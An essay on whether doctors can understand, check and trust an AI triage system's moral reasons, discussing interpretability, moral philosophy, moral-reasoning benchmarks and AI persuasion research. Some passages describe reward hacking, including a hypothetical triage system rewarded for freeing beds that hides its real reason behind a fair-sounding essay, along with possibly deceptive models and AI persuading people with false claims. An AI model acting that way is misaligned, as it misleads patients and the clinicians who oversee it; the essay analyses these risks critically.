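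Earlier learning could still help a lot. If a trained doctor can assess a familiar kind of patient in five seconds, 12 doctors could look at all 60 patients in 25 seconds, though none would have compared the whole group. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) discusses a definition of meaningful human control that requires people to make informed choices within an adequate time. Months of training might meet that requirement for familiar cases. The training would also have to keep up with changes to the system, because developers often replace a model within months and the new one may rely on different patterns.

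### New words and longer conversations

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, proposes that people could invent words for concepts that a model uses but that have no name. A useful new word would be general enough to apply widely and precise enough to convey something definite. Schut and colleagues also think that teaching machine concepts outside chess may require new language.

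Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught a language model one new word for answers of a certain length and another for more varied answers. When they put either word in a prompt, the model's answers changed accordingly. Both words stood for things people already understood, so the tests didn't show that people can learn a word for something only the model represents, which is what the hospital would need.

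In a follow-up paper later that year, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain such new words in ordinary English. Using some of these explanations in a prompt had a similar effect to using the new word. But the models also offered supposed synonyms that changed their behaviour in the right way but looked unrelated to a human reader, so a doctor who learned a concept from one of these would learn the wrong concept.

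Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose longer conversations with users in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. The model would track what a user understands, choose explanations to suit, and ask questions to find out what the user had missed. The 2023 chess preprint similarly suggested that players might learn more with extra study time and a chance to ask questions.

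Kim and colleagues offer no trial showing that people learn more this way. They admit that the proposal will be hard to evaluate, because each user's replies change the model's next response. They also consider it less suitable where the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive, since it relies on the model's cooperation and gives up some completeness.

The hospital could run its own trial. Half the doctors would spend 20 hours talking with the system, and the other half would spend the same time studying past cases alone. Both groups would then predict its verdicts on new patients. The test should also include patients the system misjudged, because a doctor who had learned only to trust the system would predict its verdicts well and approve its mistakes.

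## Whether following the computation reveals the moral reasons

A doctor who can predict the system's decisions can still doubt that they are right. Suppose the hospital replaces the language model with a scorecard simple enough to check by hand. The scorecard rates each patient from 0 to 1 on chance of survival, years of life gained and time already waited, multiplies the ratings by weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and adds the results. Two patients need the last bed.

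| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Years of life gained | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Time waited | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

B gets the bed by 0.55 to 0.53. If survival had a weight of 0.6 and years of life 0.2, A would get it by 0.58 to 0.54. With the weight for waiting fixed at 0.2, the result switches once survival counts for more than about 0.53. Anyone can follow the original sum in under a minute and see that B's longer wait and extra years outweighed A's better chance of survival. But the sum doesn't show why survival should count for 0.5 instead of 0.6.

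The sum contains other moral choices that are easier to miss. Suppose A would gain 12 years and B 24, and the hospital divided both by 40 to get the ratings, perhaps only because 40 gave round numbers. If it had divided by 60, the ratings would have been 0.2 and 0.4, and A would have won by 0.50 to 0.49 with the original weights.

No one can calculate the right weights from something more basic. Conitzer points out in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023) that logic, probability and strategy each have a precise mathematical framework, while ethics has no widely accepted one. A hospital could instead survey the public and fit the weights to the answers, and Conitzer and colleagues have proposed a method of this kind for matching kidney donors with patients. A survey would explain where the 0.5 came from, but the public could be wrong about what the weight should be.

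### Causes, considerations and justifications

Suppose a clerk mistyped B's waiting time, and the rating should have been 0.2 instead of 0.6. Without the mistake, B would have scored 0.47 and lost. The typing error is one *cause* of the decision, as is every multiplication that followed. The *consideration* behind the decision was a long wait, even though B hadn't waited long. A scorecard doesn't act on considerations as a person does, but the rating stood for a long wait and raised B's total. A *justification* would have to be something true that makes it right for B to have the bed, so a wait that never happened can't be one. Philosophers usually call these explanatory, motivating and normative reasons.

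A consideration can also be true without justifying the decision. If B really had waited longer, the hospital would still need to know whether waiting gives anyone a claim to an intensive-care bed. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel argued in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009) that serving people in order of arrival favours the well-off, who hear about treatment sooner and can travel to it faster. If they are right, the scorecard included a true fact about B that should have counted for little or nothing.

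The full record of the computation contains the causes of the decision. Finding the considerations also requires working out what the numbers represent. This is easy with a scorecard but hard with a language model, where a feature might represent either "old" or "unlikely to survive". The record doesn't contain the justification. The hospital could add the minutes of the meeting where the committee chose the weights, but these would show only what persuaded the committee, and a reader would still have to judge whether the argument was good.

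David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he complained that writers on morals slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. A reader must add a moral premise, such as that a hospital should save as many years of life as it can, to get from the record to a justification. Without such a premise, Susan could read for 63 million years and still not know whether B should have had the bed. Once she accepts one, a few facts from the record may settle the case.

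### Moral understanding and other people's word

Alison Hills, whose standard for understanding Beisbart borrows, had earlier given an account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her account, someone who understands why an act is right can follow and give explanations of why it is right, conclude from the reasons that it is right, and supply the reasons when they know only that it is right. They can also draw conclusions from reasons and supply reasons for conclusions in similar cases.

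A doctor could have all these abilities when it comes to the scorecard's results but not when it comes to what is right. She could explain perfectly why B won and say at once who would win if A had waited longer. But if A should have had the bed, then giving it to B was wrong, and she can't understand why it was right.

In one of Hills's examples, Eleanor likes eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend who is usually reliable, and the friend tells her it is. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor can't explain why, and she may have to ask again about leather shoes. She also can't justify her choice to anyone it affects. According to Hills, a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, while Eleanor would be doing it because her friend said so. Hills therefore thinks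 mature adults should treat what others tell them about morality as advice to weigh for themselves.

Defenders of deference reply that this asks too much of people who know their own judgement is poor. In *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), Karen Jones describes Peter, who lives in a shared house and is bad at noticing when a prospective housemate is sexist or racist. His housemates are better at it, and Jones argues that he should take their word. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), adds that people often ask for moral advice because their own interests might bias them, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that.

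David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues for deference on the grounds that it can reduce the risk of wronging others. Suppose a doctor decides 80 out of 100 hard cases correctly and a system decides 90 correctly. If she relies on her own judgement instead of deferring to the system, ten more patients suffer a wrong decision. She could hardly justify this to them by saying that it mattered more for her to act on her own understanding.

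Enoch's argument is persuasive if someone knows the numbers, but the hospital has no obvious way to find them. The philosopher Sarah McGrath raises this problem in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). Anyone can test a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but no later event shows which patient should have had the bed. The hospital could test the system on easy cases where everyone agrees, but getting those right is weak evidence that it will get hard cases right.

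The hospital can avoid much of this dispute by separating facts from values. Hills doesn't object to relying on others for facts, so a doctor can accept the system's survival forecasts based on its record and still judge the weights herself. She also doesn't need to judge them within the minute, because the hospital can debate them months in advance.

### Whether moral reasons fit in a short account

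Arguing about weights in advance assumes that fixed weights can be right. John McDowell rejected a similar assumption in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), where he held that nobody can reduce a good person's outlook to a set of rules. Anyone who wrote such rules, however carefully, would find cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong. He later added that someone who didn't share the concerns behind a moral word might see nothing in common among all the acts it describes.

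Jonathan Dancy gives a reason why rules would fail in this way. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and earlier work, he argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If Ann borrowed a book from Tom, that is normally a reason for her to return it to him. But if she learns that Tom stole it from the library, having borrowed it from him gives her no reason to return it to him. The scorecard's weight for waiting has the same weakness. A long wait may strengthen a patient's claim, but a patient who has stayed stable for 20 hours without a bed may need one less than the others. The hospital could add an exception for stable patients, but Dancy sees no reason to expect that a list of exceptions would be complete.

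Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn what "right" means from a limited number of examples, then apply the word to new acts. If right acts had nothing in common apart from being right, the examples would not help people judge new cases. Learning the word would be as impossible as predicting the next entry in the table of coin tosses. People do manage new cases, so right acts must share a pattern.

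McDowell's defenders can answer that right acts have their rightness in common, and that a moral upbringing teaches people to see it directly. But a child starts without moral concepts, so something else in the examples has to guide the learning. Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to have the stronger argument, though it proves less than the hospital needs. A pattern that people can learn must fit inside a brain, but it could still be too long to read. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, and if each stored a single bit, reading them all at four billion bits a year would take 25,000 years. A much shorter statement of the pattern may exist, but as with Kolmogorov complexity, nobody has a general method for finding it. English speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is grammatical, though linguists have never managed to write down all the rules.

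W. D. Ross took a middle position in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed about seven basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and thought that no formula settles which one takes priority when they conflict. If he was right, a short account can name the considerations in a case but can't give a general rule for weighing them.

Even on Dancy's view, a single decision can have a short, true reason. Ordinarily, the fact that Ann borrowed the book from Tom is a good reason to return it. But a doctor who knows the reason for giving patient B the bed must still judge whether it has the same force for patient C. She would have to learn to judge this by working through many cases, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's positions.

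### Considerations that humans might never grasp

McDowell and Dancy wrote about reasons that people recognise, even if they can't reduce them to rules. In *The Ethical Event Horizon*, Fly (2025) goes further, claiming that a superintelligent system, far more capable than any person, might identify ethical considerations that humans are incapable of understanding. The title refers to the boundary in cosmology beyond which no one can observe events.

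Fly starts from research finding that people can work with only about four items in mind at once. He argues that people therefore trace only the nearest causes and effects of an act, and rely on norms and laws as simplifications ("cognitive compression") that a superintelligence might not need. In his main example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. A person sees the trolley, the people and the switch, while a superintelligence might trace the accident back through decades of budget decisions and maintenance schedules, and forward to its psychological effects on whole communities and regulators' responses.

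The evidence is limited. Fly cites a 2024 study in which mental load under time pressure cut the share of utilitarian choices, those that save the most people, from 92.77 to 70.08 per cent. He treats this drop as impaired moral reasoning, but that follows only if the utilitarian choice was right. He also cites an analysis of many such studies suggesting that the effects may be smaller than researchers first thought.

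His argument also combines several limits that have different remedies. One is that a decision may involve too many considerations. The limit of four items applies to what people hold in their heads, and they can get round much of it with paper, time and colleagues. Fly grants that groups can handle more than individuals, but says this only moves the boundary. A short account can move it further. If 500 considerations bear on the choice between A and B and five make up most of the difference, the account can list those five and how much it leaves out. If all 500 are equally important and 260 favour B, it can give that count, and a reader can check a sample. It can't help much if each consideration changes the force of the others, as Dancy thinks they can, because then no small group determines the choice.

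A chain of consequences may also be too long for anyone to follow, but the account can give just the outcome. People can easily understand "If B gets this bed, the ward will run short of dialysis machines next week and two people will probably die", and why it matters. They can't check the forecast by reasoning, so they have to rely on the system for a fact, as they do for survival forecasts. Conitzer describes an AI system that designs drugs using a model of the body that doesn't translate well into ordinary language. Doctors could still weigh a proposed drug's expected benefits against its side effects. A long chain is also less likely to happen in full, whoever predicts it. If each of 20 steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening given the one before, the whole sequence has about a 12 per cent chance.

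A moral concept that people lack would be the hardest limit to overcome, because a short account would have to use a word they don't understand. But people do learn new moral concepts. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker tells the story of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no name for what had happened and gave personal reasons, and the office turned her down. Women who met to discuss her case found that many of them had been through the same thing, and they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

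The new term was easy to learn because it described something these women already knew. A concept unrelated to anything in human life would be much harder to teach, and people might be unable to learn it, just as a dog can't learn what a promise is. But Fly gives no example of such a concept. Budgets, maintenance schedules and psychological effects are ordinary ideas that become hard to follow only in large numbers or long chains. He admits that the idea is hard to test because nobody could describe a consideration beyond human comprehension. He takes no position on whether noticing more improves a system's ethical judgement. His claim may be true of some future system, but nothing he cites shows that it is.

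### Tests that grade the reasoning

Researchers have begun to test how well existing models handle considerations that people do understand. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that most earlier tests mainly checked whether models reached the same verdicts as people. Writing in *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral *performance*, giving acceptable answers, from moral *competence*, giving them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) follow Haas and colleagues in calling this danger the facsimile problem.

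*MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In one of its 1,000 dilemmas, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. For these dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, weighted by importance, that describe what good reasoning should include or avoid. Another model reads the chain of thought and decides which criteria it meets. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, experts wrote high-quality essays for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets of essays scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

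Across 14 models, the reasoning met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice and 53 per cent of those about identifying what matters. It met an average of 48 per cent of those about explaining how conflicting considerations trade off, which is what the scorecard's weights do. (*MoReBench* gives 41.5 in its text, but the scores it lists for each model average 47.9.) For models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, the researchers mostly had summaries of the chain of thought, so some scores may be low because the summaries left out detail. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they write out more of their steps.

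Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test scored the models too low. They asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the experts had. Three leading models included 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the experts' points, and models also raised many points the experts had left out. Zhu and Lazar then had AI models rewrite the 44 per cent of the experts' criteria that were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. With the rewritten criteria, the models' average score on their original answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

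The reply shows that much of the low score came from the wording of the criteria, but it is weaker evidence that models weigh considerations well. More general criteria are easier to meet. A model with only three billion parameters included 81.2 per cent of the experts' points in its list, so either listing considerations is easy or the automated judge was generous. A list that named survival, years of life and waiting would be complete for patients A and B but wouldn't settle the choice between them. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

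Test questions also tend to highlight the morally relevant features in advance. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *Discerning What Matters* and test whether a model detects that it needs more information. Libert and colleagues found that models do badly at separating morally relevant details from irrelevant ones, which make up most of a patient's file.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for mismatches between AI models' justifications and their choices. They used psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. AI judges placed 86 per cent of more than 600 responses from 13 models in the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent for people. Some models' justifications fitted a high stage, but the researchers thought their chosen actions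 fitted a lower one. This at most suggests a mismatch, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can choose opposite actions.

All these tests judge the text a model writes, which may not describe what produced its answer. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that *MoReBench* and similar tests don't examine a model's internal activity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examines this activity, building on earlier work that detected moral content in the first layers of a small open model. But a model can represent a moral distinction without using it to decide, just as Claude represented "Spanish" without relying on it to continue a Spanish passage.

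### Whether a model has weights to find

A reader of the scorecard at least knows that the same weights apply to everyone. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether language models behave as if they had a stable ranking of moral principles. They asked five models to compare pairs of short stories, each about a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not causing physical harm, and to say which violation was worse. If a model ranks the principles, and it calls harm worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than unfairness, it must also call harm worse than unfairness.

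Each model went through 12 sets of pairs, 60 in all. In 36 of them, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin tosses on the 21 pairs in a set would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 sets. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair in only eight of the 60 sets. When the researchers swapped which story came first, the ranking or its inconsistencies changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least serious.

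Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's answers, four of the five models had consistent and nearly identical rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. A hospital that tested its system this way might publish sensible-looking priorities that the system hadn't followed in any single set of choices.

The models had to answer without a chain of thought, and might be more consistent if they could reason first. People's moral choices also change with the order of the options. Libert and colleagues gave nine models a more realistic task, in which the model acts as an agent and must make one decision. In one scenario, it monitors a factory and finds a chemical leak, but has been told to wait for legal review before stepping in. The researchers wrote three scenarios, each in five versions that differed only in wording, and ran each version 100 times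 at five levels of seriousness.

Rewording alone changed how often one model chose an action by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. But as the stakes rose, the models' choices usually moved steadily in one direction or stayed the same, and several models were almost perfectly consistent about the leak. Three scripted scenarios are also a small sample. Libert and colleagues say a model may have a consistent policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy apart from its responses to particular wordings, and their data fit both explanations.

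The hospital could run the same test by writing the father's file five ways without changing any medical fact. If the system refuses him in two versions and admits him in three, researchers with the full record might find the phrase that made the difference. They would know what caused the refusal, but the phrase would not be a moral reason for it.

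## Whether people who understood the reasons would agree with them

Suppose the hospital finds a system whose choices don't change when someone rewords a file, and whose main reason is clear. It gave the last bed to a woman of 30, who stood to gain about 50 years of life, instead of a man of 70, who stood to gain about ten. Four people hear about the choice:

| | Accepts the choice | Rejects the choice |
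|---|---|---|
| Comprehends the reason | A nurse can predict the system's choices and thinks hospitals should save as many years of life as possible | A chaplain can predict them equally well and thinks every life counts the same, however long it will last |
| Doesn't comprehend it | A manager can't say why the man missed out, but trusts the system's record | The man's daughter can't say why either, and assumes the system made a mistake |

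Only the nurse agrees with the reason, since the manager is deferring. A good explanation would let the daughter understand the reason, but she might then agree with it, like the nurse, or disagree, like the chaplain.

### Whether fully rational people would agree

The philosopher Michael Smith made a well-known argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that everyone would want the same things done in the same circumstances if they were fully rational. He claimed that people have reasons to act only if this is true. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) sets out what full rationality involves. Fully rational people have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. They imagine their options properly, aren't depressed, and have made their desires fit together. The definition doesn't specify what they must want, so it would be a real discovery if they all wanted the same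 things.

Smith allows for differences of taste. If one patient would rather be at home than in intensive care, everyone can agree that a person with that preference should go home. Sobel replies that people would also have to agree on which preferences are only tastes. The chaplain doesn't regard equal treatment as a taste, because he thinks he should treat lives equally whether or not he wants to.

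Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once looked hopeless. But according to Sobel, much of that agreement came from faulty arguments, or from speakers who persuaded people for reasons other than the strength of their case. Often the listeners already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary or were in no position to object. Smith would need examples of very different cultures that came to agree because the arguments were good.

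Thirty years later, Smith conceded in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that his argument had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who looks for principles that people could justify to one another. Smith could not say which of them started from bad premises without already knowing what is worth wanting, which is what the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish.

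Smith now starts from what makes someone good at being an agent, a being that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. Better agents more reliably do what they have reason to do, and in a wider range of circumstances. An agent can fail at this if his later desires, or other people's, conflict with his present ones. Smith concludes that ideal agents among other ideal agents must want everyone to be able to learn and to pursue their aims, and want not to interfere with anyone. So on his view, everyone has reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever else they want.

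A selfish person might ask why he should copy an agent who lives only among ideal agents. Even if the argument works, it doesn't settle whether the woman of 30 or the man of 70 should get the only bed. The nurse and the chaplain both want to help everyone, and Smith leaves the ideal agent to balance these desires when they conflict.

Informed people disagree about this choice. In March 2020, as Covid patients filled the wards, Italy's society of intensive-care doctors said hospitals might have to set an age limit for admission. That same month, German medical societies issued guidance that ruled out choosing patients by age alone. Both groups knew the medicine, and more facts about the virus probably wouldn't have resolved their disagreement. Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin expect disputes like this to last, because they think there are several basic values and no common scale for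 measuring them.

Smith's defenders can reply that none of these doctors was fully rational, so their disagreement is no evidence against convergence. But then agreement among imperfect people is no evidence for it either. Smith also requires everyone to converge, so a single fully rational person who disagreed would be enough to break his condition. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* discusses Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to avoid harming people outside his own organisation. If that man could be fully rational, Smith would have to doubt that there are any moral facts.

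### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed hypothetical agreement as a goal for AI. He argued that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were, and should act on those wishes where people's wishes agree. His opening example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would follow his instruction without giving him what he wanted.

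He also defined a *distance* between a person's present wishes and their extrapolated ones, according to how hard it would be to explain the second to the person they are now. For the daughter, the distances could look like this:

- **Short:** she learns that a bed would only have prolonged her father's death, and readily agrees with the refusal.
- **Medium:** she would agree with it after a long education in medicine and ethics.
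- **Long:** a greatly changed version of her would agree, for reasons that she now finds completely incomprehensible.

At the first two distances, she can eventually judge the reasons herself. At the third, she has only the system's prediction that she would agree, which the doctors can't check either. Yudkowsky thinks people who act for a friend should keep to the short distance and accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees.

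He would let an AI go further, but would give it less authority to act the further it goes. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now follow, the AI shouldn't push people to eat it, but it might reasonably stop them from destroying all of it. The hospital can't easily be this cautious, because giving a bed to one patient means withholding it from another.

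People's wishes might also conflict. Yudkowsky proposes weighing wishes by how strong and settled they are rather than just counting them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. He says that if people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, suggests that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about other things. The nurse and the chaplain could easily still disagree. If the hospital's system shut down, the beds might go to whoever was nearest.

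It is also unclear whether learning more reveals what people wanted all along or gives them new wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who hopes to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game on a huge random board would end. Education could turn the hunter into the scientist, but it would be odd to tell the hunter that he had wanted to know about the game all along. A daughter who accepted the refusal after ten years of study might likewise have changed her values, and a different course of study might have changed them differently.

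### Intelligence and goals

An AI system could also have goals that people would reject however well they understood them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He imagines a machine that is far more capable than any person and has only one final goal, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

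Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's imaginary man who never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, and so would accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Monday. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but the man could still plan brilliantly. Bostrom and Smith could therefore both be right. Fully rational agents might all agree about morality, while a brilliant planner that isn't rational in Smith's sense might pursue something else.

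The orthogonality thesis is about which systems are possible, and developers may never build the strange ones. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung responds to philosophers who expect intelligence to lead to good goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can reconsider whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence should be able to as well. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of the world may be closely connected to learning to respond to its other features, so it would be hard for a system to become very intelligent without becoming morally sensitive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis.

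Dung grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what is right. But it might not act on its conclusions, because that depends on its goals. If it changed its final goal, it would usually be less likely to achieve the original one. In a short summary of the paper, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so given what he wants now, the change would be a bad idea.

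People sometimes change their deepest aims after reflection. Dung replies that the comparable human goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which people don't revise. He adds that humans may differ from AI systems in this respect.

Olle Häggström raises a second objection. Suppose there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is moved to do it. Then a superintelligence would be moved to act morally. Specialists are divided on these premises. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of philosophers who study the nature of morality leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. 41 per cent leaned towards the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates, and 45 per cent leaned against it.

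Dung accepts the premises for the sake of argument. He says the premise about motivation defines what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, the premise implies that its moral judgement wasn't sincere, so the premise doesn't show that people would be safe from such a machine.

Dung also has some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for certain results. They can train a system to become very good at obtaining almost any reward. Some systems have learned to go round in circles in a video game because that earned points. Dung leaves open whether developers could also train a system with abilities as broad as a superintelligence's to pursue almost any reward, and whether the evidence applies to systems trained in other ways.

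Suppose developers had rewarded the hospital's system for freeing beds quickly. It might admit the patients it expected either to recover or to die within days. It might still write an excellent essay on fair triage if asked, but a doctor who discovered the real reason for its choices would have good grounds to reject them.

### When a better reasoner disagrees

In a harder case, the doctor finds nothing wrong with the system's goal and believes it reasons better than she does, but still thinks its list is wrong. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) describes full deference as treating an adviser as a *guru*. If the doctor treated the system this way, she would believe whatever she expected it to believe if it had her extra evidence. If she has noticed that a patient is improving and the system hasn't, she should ask what it would conclude once it knew.

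Elga says a person who considers an adviser her equal should give its conclusion the same weight as her own. Otherwise, whenever they disagreed, she could assume that the adviser had probably made the mistake. After enough disagreements, she would conclude that she was the better judge without ever checking who was right.

If the doctor knows how often she and the system are right, she can calculate how much a disagreement should change her confidence. Suppose she correctly predicts whether a patient will survive in 80 per cent of cases, the system does so in 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, they will disagree in 26 on average, and the system will be right in 18 of those, or 69 per cent. If the system were right 99 per cent of the time, it would be right in 96 per cent of their disagreements.

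Critics object that giving both opinions equal weight ignores who reasoned well. On what Elga calls the *right reasons* view, a doctor who weighed the evidence correctly need not give way to an equally able colleague who weighed it badly. That may be true, but it is little help to a doctor who can't tell which of them weighed it correctly. Able philosophers also disagree about whether to give equal weight, so its supporters face the awkward consequence that they would have to give their critics' view equal weight too.

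The advice is hardest to follow in ethics, and Elga's own defence of it suggests why. He imagines two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many connected questions, so even if they set abortion aside, each thinks the other is usually wrong on such matters, and neither has to treat the other as an equally good judge. The chaplain and the nurse would likewise rate the system by their own moral views. The chaplain thinks years of life shouldn't count, so he sees mistakes throughout its record, while the nurse sees mostly good decisions.

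*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) considers how a field can have experts if they disagree with each other. One possibility is that they know the answers only to secondary questions, about the arguments and evidence, and not to the primary question. The system could accurately report every argument about age and triage without anyone having shown that its answer on whether age should count is reliable.

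Chess players who doubt AlphaZero's strange queen retreat can test it by playing on from the position. When they lose, they learn that the move was good without having to see its point, and after enough games they would be foolish not to defer to the engine. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, write that for safety's sake people want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman. But ethics has no result like checkmate to settle whose judgment was better, which is the problem Sarah McGrath raised about moral experts. After ten years of survival figures, the chaplain would still say that the hospital had measured the wrong thing.

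The doctor can gather some evidence without a final score by checking whether the system gets its facts right, avoids contradicting itself, and raises considerations that she accepts as important on reflection. If it does this often, she has a reason to listen when they disagree. But her acceptance is evidence of its judgement only if she accepted those points because they were good.

### AI systems that out-argued experts

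*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who were trained to persuade or had proved good at it. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

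The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
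|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead compares AI with the coached debaters in the second experiment alone, so that row adds up to a slightly different total.) Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

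Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54-word messages. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

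Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive a group was, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of just 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

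The participants may have been reasonable to change their minds, since someone who hears 37 relevant facts has more reason to do so than someone who hears 12, if the facts are true and fairly chosen. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so something else about long, fast messages may also have persuaded people. The participants were strangers in an online survey, and a doctor might know enough to resist. But if false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, the daughter's agreement after a long conversation with the hospital's system would be weak evidence that the system was right.

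### Telling conviction from persuasion

The hospital could start by randomly giving half its doctors the system's best case for admitting the 70-year-old man and the other half its best case for refusing him. If most of the doctors in each group were convinced, the hospital would learn more about the system's skill at persuasion than about the patient. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't run this test, but they cite separate studies in which AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs and to adopt them.

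Suppose the system can convince 60 doctors in 100 of a true claim and 55 in 100 of a false one (these numbers are invented). A doctor who thought the claim had a 50 per cent chance of being true, and is now convinced, has grounds to raise that only to 52 per cent. If the system could convince only 10 in 100 of a false claim, she could raise it to 86 per cent. She might also trust the claim because the system argues only for what it has judged to be right, but then she is deferring to its judgment.

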